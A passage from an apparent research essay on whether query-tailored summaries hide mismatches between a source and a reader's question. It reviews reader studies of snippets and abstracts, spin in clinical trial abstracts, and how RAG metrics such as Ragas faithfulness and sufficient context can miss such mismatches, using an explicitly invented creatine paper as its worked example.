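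Wolf, Alpert and colleagues (2003), in *Comparing Search Results Summaries for Technical Support Documents*, had 38 computing professionals look for the solutions to 24 technical problems, each with ten search results. The group that saw tailored snippets of the results chose the right document 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the group that saw neutral abstracts and 76% for the group that saw only titles. Correct choices took an average of 114 seconds with the snippets and 92 with the abstracts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

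These neutral abstracts were better than the opening of a document. Wolf and colleagues had studied each type of document on the support site and written rules for choosing the sections that described its contents. Three of the ten people who saw the abstracts often picked the right document without opening anything, and were about as accurate as the rest of their group. Tailoring may therefore have done so well in the experiments with news partly because the neutral summaries there were weak. However, everyone in this study could open a document before choosing it, so a misleading snippet might have slowed them down without causing an error.

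*Summary in Context* (Mcdonald and Chen, 2006) reports the largest of these reader experiments, which tested neutral, tailored and mixed extracts on 297 people. Neutral extracts worked best when people were browsing, while tailored and mixed ones worked better when they were searching for something. The mixed extracts combined query words with information about the document's structure, so a summary can keep some of the wider context without losing the benefits of tailoring.

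### From extracts to sentences written by a model

These results may not carry over to summaries that a language model writes. Unlike a model-written summary, an extract can contain the question's words only if the source does, so the presence or absence of those words is some evidence of whether the source matches the question.

Sanderson's test shows that the warning can be useful. About 11% of the articles his program processed contained none of the topic's own words, and all but one of these were irrelevant. The program also looked for 70 related words and phrases for each topic. If an article contained none of these either, the program displayed a message telling the reader to treat the article as irrelevant.

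If the creatine paper's abstract lacked the background sentence about older adults, readers of an extracted summary would get a similar warning. No sentence the extractor could print would mention older adults, and the reader might wonder why. A language model could still write "Creatine may support memory in older adults", because it can take the missing words from the question.

An earlier type of text generator included the query's words by design. Chen, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *Abstractive Snippet Generation*, trained programs to write snippets for web pages. Their tailored versions started with the query's words and wrote outwards in both directions, so the words were guaranteed to appear, and a reader learns nothing about the page from seeing them. Language models don't follow this procedure, but prompting them to use the question's terms could have a similar effect.

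Extracts also show the query's words in their original context. Tombros and Sanderson gave this as a main reason for their readers' accuracy, and Sanderson's test offers some support. Adding the 70 related terms to the topic's words when choosing passages did not make his two judges more accurate. He suggested that readers mainly need to see how a document uses the words of their query. A generated sentence replaces that context with the model's description of it.

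Fluent writing may make that account more convincing than it should be. Readers of an extract can at least see from its abrupt starts and dangling pronouns that something is missing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that readers who lack expertise or don't make the effort will judge explanations by superficial cues such as fluency. It also found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. This evidence is indirect because the study concerned trust in models' answers, not judgements of a source's relevance.

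Generated summaries may also do better than extracts, because a model can combine details from different sentences and report that something is absent, as summary C does. An extractor can report an absence only if the source contains a suitable sentence.

*Facilitating Physicians' Access to Information via Tailored Text Summarization*, by Elhadad, McKeown and colleagues, reports an early experiment with doctors on what tailored summaries might achieve. The researchers built a program that read a patient's record and a set of journal articles, discarded findings that did not apply to the patient, and combined the rest into a short summary using phrases from the articles. Doctors and a medical student had up to 15 minutes per case to select the findings relevant to a patient. The researchers compared these selections with those of an expert, who had spent about four hours on the three cases.

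Participants scored an average of 27.7 with the tailored summaries, 16.0 with a plain list of articles and 13.9 with neutral extracts, on a 100-point scale that combined precision and recall. They selected about 14 findings per case with either kind of summary, so the higher score with tailored summaries reflects better choices rather than selecting more findings. One participant found the neutral extract so unhelpful that she stopped using it and went straight to the articles.

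The evidence is limited because only six of the 12 recruits provided usable results, and the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The tailored summaries were also much shorter, averaging 8 sentences compared with 37 for the extracts. The program tailored them by comparing the findings with the patient's characteristics, so it checked for some of the mismatches that a summary written to sound responsive could hide.

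A limited search of research from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment that gave readers tailored and neutral summaries written by a modern language model and measured how accurately the readers judged the sources. Schott and colleagues compared generated overviews with no overviews. Mohtadi and colleagues compared judgements based on summaries with judgements based on full documents, but the judges were language models.

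In 2020, Chen and colleagues generated snippets with and without forcing in the query's words, and had crowd workers use them to select relevant documents. But forcing in the words made the snippets significantly less fluent, so any difference in usefulness could be due to poor writing as well as to tailoring. Current models avoid this problem because they can write fluently with or without the question. An experiment could now compare tailored and neutral versions of both extracts and generated summaries of the same sources. In an extract, missing question words can warn readers that a source is only weakly relevant. If generated summaries lose that warning, tailoring should increase false acceptances more for them than for extracts.

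## Whether a neutral abstract would reveal the mismatch

The claim's third premise is that a neutral summary would keep the details that a tailored one drops, but a summary written without knowledge of the question can still be incomplete or biased. Researchers have used three quite different kinds of text as neutral summaries.

### Abstracts, openings and machine summaries

Authors write most scientific abstracts themselves, and they know the study well but also want people to read and cite it. A document's opening sentences usually give the main news in a newspaper article and background in a scientific paper, while in a long report they may be a preface. A generic machine summary is meant to cover the main points, but how well it does so depends on the program.

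The creatine paper shows how much the choice matters. The two machine summaries in the table are invented, like the paper.

| Neutral text | Wording | Men's age | Lack of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's abstract | All five sentences | Given | Given |
| Opening sentence | Creatine has been proposed as an aid to memory in older adults. | Missing; the text suggests older adults | Missing |
| Careful machine summary (N) | In 40 sleep-deprived young men, creatine quickened reactions but did not change digit span. | Given | Given |
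| Loose machine summary | Creatine quickens reactions after sleep loss. | Missing | Given |

The experiments on readers also used different baselines. Tombros and Sanderson used the openings of news articles, while Wolf and colleagues used carefully constructed abstracts. A result obtained with one kind of neutral text may not hold for another.

### Judging documents from titles and abstracts

Decades before web search, library scientists studied whether people can judge a document without reading it. They called a stand-in for the document, such as its title or abstract, a "surrogate". In *Relevance*, a review of about 160 papers, Mizzaro (1997) defined a surrogate's quality as how closely judgements based on it match judgements based on the whole document.

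The earliest experiments found little difference between surrogates and full texts for selecting relevant documents. *A Re-Evaluation of Machine-Generated Abstracts* (1960) describes one with 25 people in five matched groups, each given a different kind of text, one of them the complete documents. The groups were about equally good at picking out relevant documents, but the group with complete texts did significantly better at answering 72 questions. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *Comparisons of four types of lexical indicators of content*, found the same pattern when comparing abstracts with full texts, using 100 questions.

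The 1960 experiment had only five people per group, so it could have missed a sizeable difference in selection. The question scores may be more relevant here than the selection results. People can often tell from a few words whether a document is on their topic, but they need details, such as who took part in a study, to spot a mismatch. The groups without full texts did worse on the questions, which required knowing what the documents contained.

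Later studies disagreed with one another. According to Mizzaro, Saracevic compared judgements from titles, abstracts and full texts in 1969 and found significant differences. Hagerty tested abstracts of 30, 60 and 300 words in 1967 and found that longer ones led to judgements closer to those from the full document. But Thompson found in 1973 that adding an abstract made no difference to how well people's quick first judgements matched their final ones. Mizzaro noted that none of these studies found longer surrogates to be worse.

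Kent, Belzer and colleagues (1967), in *Relevance Predictability in Information Retrieval Systems*, tested how well abstracts and other surrogates predicted the way people with a real interest in the results would judge the full document. Abstracts did not stand out. A document's first and last paragraphs together did consistently better than the other surrogates, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The last paragraph of a paper often states what the study found, which the opening alone may not do.

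Marcus, Kugel and Benenfeld (1978) give the clearest figures in *Catalog information and text as indicators of relevance*. They compared users' relevance judgements based on each part of a library catalogue entry with the same users' judgements based on the full text, and scored how well the two matched.

| Part of the catalogue entry | Match with full-text judgements |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.64 |
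| Matching subjects | 0.67 |
| All subjects | 0.70 |
| Abstract | 0.73 |

Abstracts did better than titles, but not by much given that they are many times as long. The two middle rows may be a small test of tailoring. If "matching subjects" were the subject terms that matched the user's search, as the name suggests, showing only those terms informed users slightly less well than showing all of them. But the gap is only 0.03, and Marcus and colleagues found that scores rose with length anyway.

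A single score for agreement also can't show whether people accepted too many documents or rejected too many. According to Mizzaro's review, Rees and Schultz found in 1967 that judges became stricter when they had more information. If this applies to information about the document, people who see only a short surrogate may tend to accept too many, whether or not the surrogate is tailored to the question.

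### What abstracts leave out

An abstract has room for a study's main results and little else. Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug reports in a table that some patients developed a cough. The paper is useful to someone who wants to know whether the drug causes coughing, but the abstract may well omit this result. That person would probably reject the paper after reading only the abstract, whereas a summary written to answer their question could include the result from the table.

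Studies of search engines have found that abstracts miss relevant material in this way. *Retrieval Performance in a Full Text Journal Article Database* reports that searching the full text of articles gave the most complete results, though searching abstracts and subject terms found some documents that the full-text search missed. Searching titles added no relevant documents. Articles were also more likely to be relevant if the search word appeared in more than four paragraphs, so many articles that mention it only once or twice are presumably irrelevant. A tailored summary that displays one of those brief mentions could make an irrelevant article look useful, or reveal a relevant one that the abstract would have hidden.

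The biomedical evidence collected in *Less is More* shows that abstracts can also disagree with their own papers. A wrong percentage seldom affects whether a paper fits a question, but incomplete reporting of harms matters if the reader is asking about harms.

### Spin in abstracts

Authors can also report a study accurately and still mislead readers about it. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* defines spin as reporting that stresses a treatment's benefits even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant, or that distracts readers from inconclusive results. The definition applies whether or not the authors meant to mislead.

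*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials whose main results were not significant. It found spin in the results section of 41% of the abstracts and in the conclusions of 48%. Three of the spin methods resemble mismatches in outcome, population and comparison.

| What the abstract's results focused on | Share of abstracts | Problem for a reader |
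|---|---|---|
| A significant secondary outcome | 14% | The result concerns a different outcome |
| A significant result in a subgroup | 11% | The result concerns only some of the patients |
| A significant change within one group | 9% | The result does not compare the treatment with the alternative |

In these cases, the trial itself may fit the reader's question. If someone asks whether a drug prevents heart attacks, a trial that measured heart attacks and found no difference is good evidence. An abstract that dwells on some other benefit draws attention away from that evidence, so a reader who rightly accepts the paper may still reach the wrong conclusion.

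Estimates of how common spin is depend heavily on the definition. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* used a broad one that includes omitting methods or results, or reporting them unfaithfully. By that standard, nearly every author-written abstract in the field was an unreliable guide to its paper. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that balanced and misleading accounts are not always easy to tell apart.

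Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin on readers in a randomised trial called SPIIN, published in 2014. They took abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, rewrote them without it, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to the different versions. The clinicians gave ratings from 0 to 10. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* gives the average differences:

| Rating | Effect of spin | p-value |
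|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the treatment | +0.71 | 0.030 |
| Rigour of the trial | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Interest in reading the full paper | +0.77 | 0.029 |

The effect on perceived benefit was modest, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so it could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The lower ratings for rigour suggest that some clinicians noticed a problem with the abstracts, but on average they still thought better of the treatment. (The review of robotic physiotherapy says that spin made the trials seem more rigorous, which is the reverse of the reported difference. Researchers' own descriptions of a study can be wrong too.)

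SPIIN shows that the wording of a neutral summary can mislead even experts, but it did not test whether readers accept irrelevant papers. Its last result suggests a possible remedy, because readers who want to see the full paper may discover what the abstract played down. They may have to look beyond the paper's conclusions, though, since in the cardiovascular trials spin was slightly more common in the conclusions of the full papers (54%) than in those of the abstracts (48%).

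### One-sentence summaries by researchers and models

Search tools rarely have room for a whole abstract, so a neutral summary would usually have to be much shorter. For *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 short summaries that researchers had written of other people's papers for annotated bibliographies, mostly in biology and medicine. The summaries averaged 25 words and the papers' abstracts 192. They then had five open-weight models summarise the same abstracts, with the length of the researcher's version as a guide.

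Even an expert can lose a detail when summarizing a paper. In one pair in the collection, the abstract is about a stretch of cattle DNA that affects milk production, but the researcher described the paper as showing how to map such stretches in "farm animals". Someone looking for evidence about pigs could easily accept the paper after reading that sentence, although the paper's title mentions dairy cattle.

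Lyu and Ke also estimated which part of the abstract each summary's words came from. Researchers and models both drew mostly on the results and least on the study's stated aim. That is sensible in a 25-word summary, but the ages and condition of participants usually appear elsewhere in an abstract, so a short neutral summary may lose the same details as a short tailored one.

All five models also wrote summaries that standard formulas rated as harder to read than the original abstracts. Four of the five used fewer names and other specific references per 100 words than the researchers did. The exception, gpt-oss, averaged 62 words per summary, so it also had more room. These measures of style and specificity don't show how many summaries were accurate. Stronger models have since appeared, but the 25-word limit applies to them too.

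Together with Peters and Chin-Yee's results, these findings suggest that a generic machine summary is a poor substitute for an author's abstract when the aim is to reveal a mismatch, unless someone has checked that the summary keeps the relevant details.

### What structured abstracts reveal

Many medical journals require structured abstracts, in which authors fill in set headings. The headings cover much the same elements that GRADE reviewers compare with their question. A structured version of the creatine abstract might look like this:

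| Heading | Text | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To test whether creatine offsets the effects of sleep loss | The study asked a different question |
| Participants | Forty men aged 19 to 28 | None were older adults |
| Intervention | Creatine or placebo for seven days, then 24 hours awake | The course was short and the men were exhausted |
| Outcomes | Reaction time; digit span, a memory test | Only one outcome concerns memory |
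| Results | Reaction time 8% faster with creatine; no difference in digit span | Memory did not improve |

The background sentence about older adults is gone because it doesn't fit under any of the headings, although some journals include one for background. Headings also make omissions easier to notice. Missing details such as the participants' ages are easy to overlook in ordinary prose, but a reader who sees only "forty volunteers" under "Participants" may wonder who they were.

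A properly completed structured abstract should expose four of the seven kinds of mismatch defined earlier: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It will usually expose a mismatch in entity too, since the authors have to name what they tested. Date mismatches are harder to detect, because an abstract can't cover changes that happened after it was written. A false presupposition is part of the reader's question, so an abstract will reveal it only if the study happened to test it.

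Headings don't prevent spin, because authors still choose what to put under "Results" and "Conclusions". A structured abstract also describes the study as a whole, so it probably wouldn't highlight the creatine paragraph in the care-home report or the cough in the blood-pressure trial. It can therefore be accurate, and complete by the journal's rules, but still lead the reader to reject a source that answers the question.

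### When an abstract is a fair standard

A neutral abstract is a fair standard for judging a tailored summary when the reader's question is about the study's main comparison and the abstract states who took part, what they received and what the researchers measured. Structured abstracts of clinical trials often include these details. If such an abstract gives the participants' ages and a tailored summary of similar length could have included them but didn't, it is reasonable to say the summary concealed them.

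The test for concealment fails when the abstract is poor. If the abstract and the summary written to answer a question both omit a mismatch, it doesn't count as concealed, even though readers of either would be misled. A study that used vague or spun abstracts as its baseline could therefore find little concealment but many misled readers.

Researchers make the opposite error if they use abstracts to decide which sources are relevant. Readers who accepted the blood-pressure trial because a tailored summary mentioned the cough would be right, but the researchers would record a false acceptance because the abstract omits it. When the relevant material is a secondary finding, a harm or a single passage in a long document, researchers have to check the full source to tell whether the reader was right. They also have to do this for most web pages and news articles, which have no abstract, even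 if they use the opening in place of one.

People can disagree about whether a source is relevant even when they have the full text. In a review of research on relevance, Saracevic (2007) found that when two people judge the same documents, the sets they call relevant typically overlap by around 30%. Experts working under laboratory conditions can reach 80% or more. An experiment on summaries therefore needs judges who know the subject and have access to the full texts. Otherwise, researchers will mistake ordinary differences of opinion for the effects of a summary.

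## Why faithfulness scores can miss a mismatch

Experts would take too long to read every source in full when a tool writes thousands of summaries, so developers use automatic scores. The claim's fifth premise is that these scores miss concealed mismatches. Whether they do depends on which texts each score compares.

### Three pairs of texts and three scores

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed one score for each pair of texts in a RAG system: question and source, source and answer, and question and answer. A language model assigns the scores without needing a correct answer to compare against. The same scores can apply to a tailored summary, which is in effect a short answer written from one source.

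| Pair | Score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and source | Faithfulness | Statements the source supports ÷ all statements in the answer |
| Answer and question | Answer relevance | Average similarity between the question and questions generated from the answer |
| Source and question | Context relevance | Sentences needed to answer the question ÷ all sentences in the source |

For faithfulness, the judge splits the answer into short statements and decides whether the source supports each one. If S is the set of statements and V the set of supported ones,

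Faithfulness = |V| ÷ |S|

For answer relevance, a model sees only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. A program then measures how similar they are to the user's own question, q, much as dense retrieval compares a question with passages:

Answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

The idea is that a good answer should lead back to the question. The score takes no account of whether the answer is true.

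For context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question. If it finds none, or concludes that the source cannot answer the question, it returns "Insufficient Information".

The software has changed since 2023. According to Ragas' *answer relevance* page, the program now generates three questions by default. Ragas' *nvidia metrics* page describes a context relevance score that is calculated by asking a judge to rate the retrieved text in two separate requests, without counting sentences. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, keeps faithfulness and answer relevance but replaces context relevance with context precision (how much of the retrieved text is relevant) and context recall (how much of the necessary information it contains).

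Es and colleagues checked their original scores on 50 Wikipedia pages. Each test gave the judge two answers or two sources, and human annotators had already chosen the better one. The scores matched the annotators' choices in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance.

However, ChatGPT wrote each question from the introduction of the page used as its source, so the source always contained the answer. The researchers made worse sources mostly by adding sentences from related pages. The test therefore showed whether context relevance detects padding, but not whether it detects a poor match like the creatine paper.

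### Faithfulness of the creatine summaries

Here are the faithfulness scores of the four invented summaries, worked out by hand with the abstract as the source.

| Summary | Statements | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| N: In 40 sleep-deprived young men, creatine quickened reactions but did not change digit span. | The participants; the faster reactions; the unchanged digit span | 3 of 3 |
| A: Creatine improved cognitive performance compared with placebo. | The improvement; the comparison with placebo | 2 of 2 |
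| B: Creatine may support memory in older adults. | The possible benefit | 0 of 1 |
| C: Does not study older adults; in young men, memory did not improve. | The absence of older adults; the unchanged memory | 2 of 2 |

A gets a full score if the judge counts reaction time as cognitive performance. B fails because it is based only on the abstract's background sentence. But a lenient judge could pass B because "may" is such a weak word.

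C is faithful, but the judge has to work out from the men's ages that the study included no older adults. A judge that looked for a sentence to match each statement might reject the statement about older adults, and C would then score 1 of 2, below A.

A careful judge therefore catches B but gives the same score to A, which conceals the mismatch, and C, which mostly reveals it.

Context relevance can't distinguish A from C either, because it doesn't look at the summary. A judge might pick out the abstract's first and last sentences, for a score of 2 in 5, or return "Insufficient Information", which amounts to zero. Either result is a useful warning that the paper may be only weakly relevant. But all four summaries describe the same paper, so they get the same score whether or not they mention this.

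The original formula can also give a long document a low score even when it fits the question well. Suppose the report on food in care homes has 500 sentences, five of which describe the creatine trial. Its context relevance is 1%, compared with a possible 40% for the creatine abstract, although the report is the better source for the question.

### How answer relevance can favour the worst summary

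Ragas measures similarity with a trained model, so nobody can calculate answer relevance exactly by hand, but counting shared words gives a rough estimate. A simple similarity score divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two word counts. The user's question has five main words: creatine, improve, memory, older and adults.

| Summary | A question it might lead to | Similarity |
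|---|---|---|
| B | Does creatine support memory in older adults? | 4 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.80 |
| C | Did the study include older adults, and did memory improve in young men? | 4 ÷ √(5 × 8) = 0.63 |
| A | Does creatine improve cognitive performance? | 2 ÷ √(5 × 4) = 0.45 |

C's score would fall to 0.45 if the model generated only "Did memory improve in young men?" A trained model would recognise related words and give different figures, but B, which misrepresents the paper most, would probably still score highest because it is almost the user's question turned into a statement.

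An honest summary may be penalized further if it is noncommittal. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* page documents a re-implementation that follows the core logic of Ragas. Each time the model generates a question, it also flags whether the answer is noncommittal. If it flags the answer every time, the score is zero.

C would probably avoid this penalty, since it reports a definite result in young men. But "This paper does not show whether creatine helps older adults' memory" could easily get zero. The rule makes sense for a system that avoids questions it could answer, but when the source doesn't answer the question, an accurate summary has to be noncommittal about the answer.

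A developer who compared prompts by answer relevance alone could therefore choose the one that produces B. Adding faithfulness to the comparison would penalize B but not A.

### Whether a stricter judge should reject A

A's breadth is a good reason to reject it. "Cognitive performance" includes memory, and the study's only memory test showed no improvement. A judge who required support for everything the term covers would give A a score of 1 out of 2.

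But a judge can't reject every broader term, because summaries need them. For example, N calls men aged 19 to 28 "young men" without misleading anyone. A workable rule might be to reject a broader term when it covers something the study tested with a different result, as A's does, or something the question asks about that the study did not test.

Even this rule would not be enough, because a developer could replace A with the abstract's fourth sentence, "Reaction time was 8% faster with creatine than with placebo." No judge could call that sentence unfaithful, but it still omits the men's ages, their lack of sleep and the memory result.

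Faithfulness is a kind of precision, since it checks only what the summary includes. To count omissions, the judge also needs a list of what the summary should include. For the creatine question, the list might contain three facts: the men were young, they were short of sleep, and their memory score did not change. N includes all three, C includes two, and A and B include none.

The list depends on the question, since someone who asked whether creatine quickens the reactions of tired young men would not need the memory result. The judge therefore has to consider the question, the source and the summary together, and none of the three Ragas scores is based on all of them. It also seems better to report omissions separately from faithfulness, because every short summary omits something and most omissions are harmless.

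More accurate judging would not fix this. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) asked two experts to score the faithfulness of 50 answers. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other, and at 0.83 and 0.77 with those of the automatic judge, GPT-5.1. But the instructions were only to check whether the source supported each claim in the answer. Experts who followed them would also have given full marks to the sentence about reaction time.

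The same researchers found that short answers have an advantage. They had a model answer 50 questions under three length instructions, using the same retrieved text each time.

| Instruction | Average length (tokens, or word pieces) | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| A detailed answer | 249 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

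On average, each extra 100 tokens lowered the score by about 0.13 points, and adjusting for length reversed the ranking of the short and detailed answers. Factors other than length also affect the score. In another comparison, a prompt that asked for a citation for each claim and an explicit warning if the retrieved text was insufficient scored 0.77, while a prompt for one concise sentence scored 0.61.

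Adding the participants' ages to a summary like A, which already has full marks, cannot raise its score and could lower it if the judge makes a mistake, so the measure gives developers no reason to include such details.

### Support and the absence of contradiction

Different software can use the word "faithfulness" for different tests. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of finding sources for 250 biomedical questions. They also had the model, GPT-4o mini, answer the questions without sources. A program called DeepEval scored the answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

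| | With sources (range of five methods) | Without sources |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.893–0.902 | 0.978 |
| Answer relevance | 0.658–0.701 | 0.287 |

The answers without sources scored highest for faithfulness because DeepEval looks for claims that contradict the source, and no claim can contradict an empty source. The Ragas formula counts only claims that the source supports, so any answer that made claims without a source would score zero. Bal and Puhan call the high score they found a measurement artefact and warn that faithfulness alone is an unreliable sign of quality.

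The difference matters for badly matched sources as well as for missing ones, because a test for contradictions gets easier to pass the less a source contains about the subject of the question. The creatine abstract contains no results for older adults, so it can't contradict a claim about them. B would get full marks on this test, and so would the fabricated claim "Creatine improved memory in older adults".

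Bal and Puhan recommend reading faithfulness alongside answer relevance. This exposes the answers without sources, but it would not expose B, which is very close to the question. Some of the low answer relevance may also come from the model following the system's standard prompt, which told it to report insufficient evidence when the documents did not contain enough information. A judge would probably give such replies a low score. Bal and Puhan themselves describe the answers as generic biomedical text that missed the specific question.

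Bal and Puhan's comparison of five retrieval methods also provides evidence about the fifth premise. With the best method, 85% of the retrieved text was relevant, compared with 67% for the worst, but faithfulness was 0.90 for both. They suggest that the prompt kept the model close to its sources regardless of their quality. This is desirable, but it also means that the faithfulness score did not reflect the drop in relevance. They used the same model to write and to judge, and had no human ratings to compare with the scores.

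### Retrieval quality and faithfulness across 113 systems

Levy and colleagues tested this relationship on a larger scale. They built many versions of a RAG system by varying eight of its parts, such as how it splits documents and whether it reranks the results. For 113 versions, they had both an average faithfulness score and a retrieval score, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

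The correlation was −0.01, so knowing how well a version retrieved documents was essentially no help in predicting how faithful its answers were. Levy and colleagues cautioned that pooling several sets of questions can hide a relationship within each set, so they also calculated the correlation for each set.

| Questions used for faithfulness | Correlation with retrieval quality | p-value |
|---|---|---|
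| HotpotQA | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| MuSiQue | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| SQuAD v2 | +0.10 | 0.30 |

None of these differs significantly from zero. With 113 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure runs from about −0.19 to 0.18, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

The result is weaker evidence about individual answers than it first appears, because the study compared systems. It didn't test whether an answer written from poor sources gets the same faithfulness score as one written from good sources. The retrieval scores came from 93 queries and the faithfulness scores from a different set of 56 questions, and even the separate correlations used each version's overall retrieval score. Clear conflicts were also uncommon, as six of the 113 versions combined high faithfulness with weak retrieval and seven did the opposite.

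The study also tested the same systems as the document collection grew from about 5,000 to 200,000. In the standard version, the retrieval score fell from 0.86 to 0.79 and the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 16% to 9%, but faithfulness rose from 0.74 to 0.79, as the fifth premise predicts. In two more elaborate versions, however, faithfulness fell along with retrieval. The standard version's drop in exact matches is also only three answers if each run had 43 questions, as in the study's main comparison.

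Levy and colleagues offer several possible reasons why faithfulness can stay the same or rise as retrieval gets worse, but they did not test which was right. The larger collection may have contained other documents with the same information, which would be harmless. Or the model may have given safer, less specific answers when its sources were poor. If the sources and the answers both become vaguer, faithfulness can rise without the answers improving.

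### Irrelevant passages behind correct medical answers

The most detailed human check of how models use weak sources comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of a US licensing exam, each with and without retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts examined the answers and made 80,502 judgements.

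For each question, the system retrieved 16 passages. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a good answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the 16 passages supported only a third of the necessary statements.

The models then had to choose which passages to cite.

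| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Relevant passages cited per question | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited per question | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct statements among those citing relevant passages | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Correct statements among those citing irrelevant passages | 95.2% | 85.5% |

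Both models did better than chance, since relevant passages made up about 40% of their citations but only 22% of the passages they received. Still, a reader who assumed that a cited passage helped answer the question would have been wrong about 60% of the time.

The last two rows show that checking an answer can reveal little about its sources. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, its statement was still correct 95% of the time, perhaps because the fact was in its training data. Checking only whether the statements were true would have turned up almost no problems. Llama's gap of eight percentage points would have been easier to notice.

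Kim and colleagues' scores measure whether statements were true, not whether the cited passage supported them, so they are not faithfulness scores. A true statement can lack support from the cited passage, or it can be fully supported by a passage that doesn't help to answer the question, in which case it would still count as faithful. The study does not show how often each case occurred.

Its standard of relevance is also narrow in that it counts a passage as irrelevant if the passage supports a correct side point but no necessary statement. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

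Some of the harm showed up in the answers. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell by six percentage points, from 68%, and the share of necessary statements that Llama's answers covered fell by about five points. Faithfulness scores could not have detected the drop in coverage, because they do not measure what an answer leaves out.

### Sufficient context

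*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter test of the source. A text is sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. The text must contain everything needed for a definite answer, so a text whose information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is not sufficient.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the test with a question about the 404 "Page Not Found" error. The question is which famous laboratory had the room that the code is said to be named after. A text explaining that the error appears when a server can't find a page is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

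This test avoids two weaknesses of the original context relevance score. A 500-sentence report can be sufficient because of five sentences, and a short text can be insufficient even if all of it is on the right topic. The test also doesn't need an answer, so a system can apply it before writing one.

Joren and colleagues had a language model do the rating. Their prompt asks it to list the questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the user's question, then to answer them and decide. For the creatine abstract, the steps might be:

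1. Did the study test creatine? Yes.
2. Did it measure memory? Yes.
3. Did it include older adults? No, so the abstract is insufficient.

The method was tested on 115 deliberately difficult cases that people had labelled. Many of the texts contained related information or names from the question, but not enough to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases when the prompt included a worked example, and in 87% without one.

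The researchers also recorded what models did when the text was insufficient, which was true of 45% of the cases.

| Model | Correct answer | No answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |

These five models usually declined to answer, as they should have, but gave a wrong answer in 15% to 40% of cases. The models all date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. Each rate is also based on only about 50 questions, so a single answer changes it by about two percentage points.

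Giving the models retrieved text made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no answer to 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro but barely changed for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with the right text can answer more questions. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions with no text and 66% with insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may also have been harder, so the two figures may not be fully comparable, but the gap is large. Related text seems to have made Gemma more confident even when it didn't supply the answer.

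Sufficiency is a limited test for mismatches because it is a yes-or-no label, and many mismatched sources are still useful. The warfarin trials, for instance, were the best available evidence on bleeding in dialysis patients, but a strict judge would probably call them insufficient because they studied other people. Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes answered correctly from insufficient text, partly because the text filled a gap in the models' knowledge. They suggested a graded score as future work. They also left questions with false premises out of one of their main sets, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle an invented idiom.

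### Whether context relevance already solves the problem

A developer could reply that nobody should rely on faithfulness alone. Context relevance is meant to detect poor sources, and the creatine abstract would score low on it however good summary A looked. The description of *ragR* argues more generally that reading the scores together helps to distinguish poor retrieval from poor writing.

This reply is good but incomplete. The fifth premise is too strong if it means that no standard check can detect a mismatch. But the check helps a reader only under certain conditions.

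The developer has to compute the faithfulness score on the original source. Suppose a system turns the creatine abstract into summary B, and a second model reads the summary and answers, "Creatine may help older people's memory."

| Check | Computed on the abstract | Computed on summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the answer | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Context relevance | 0 or 2 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
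| Sufficient context | No | Probably yes |

Answer relevance is high in both cases because the metric doesn't use the source. If the system computes its scores on the summary, every check passes. Even the sufficiency test offers little protection, because Joren and colleagues deliberately let a text count as sufficient when its answer is wrong.

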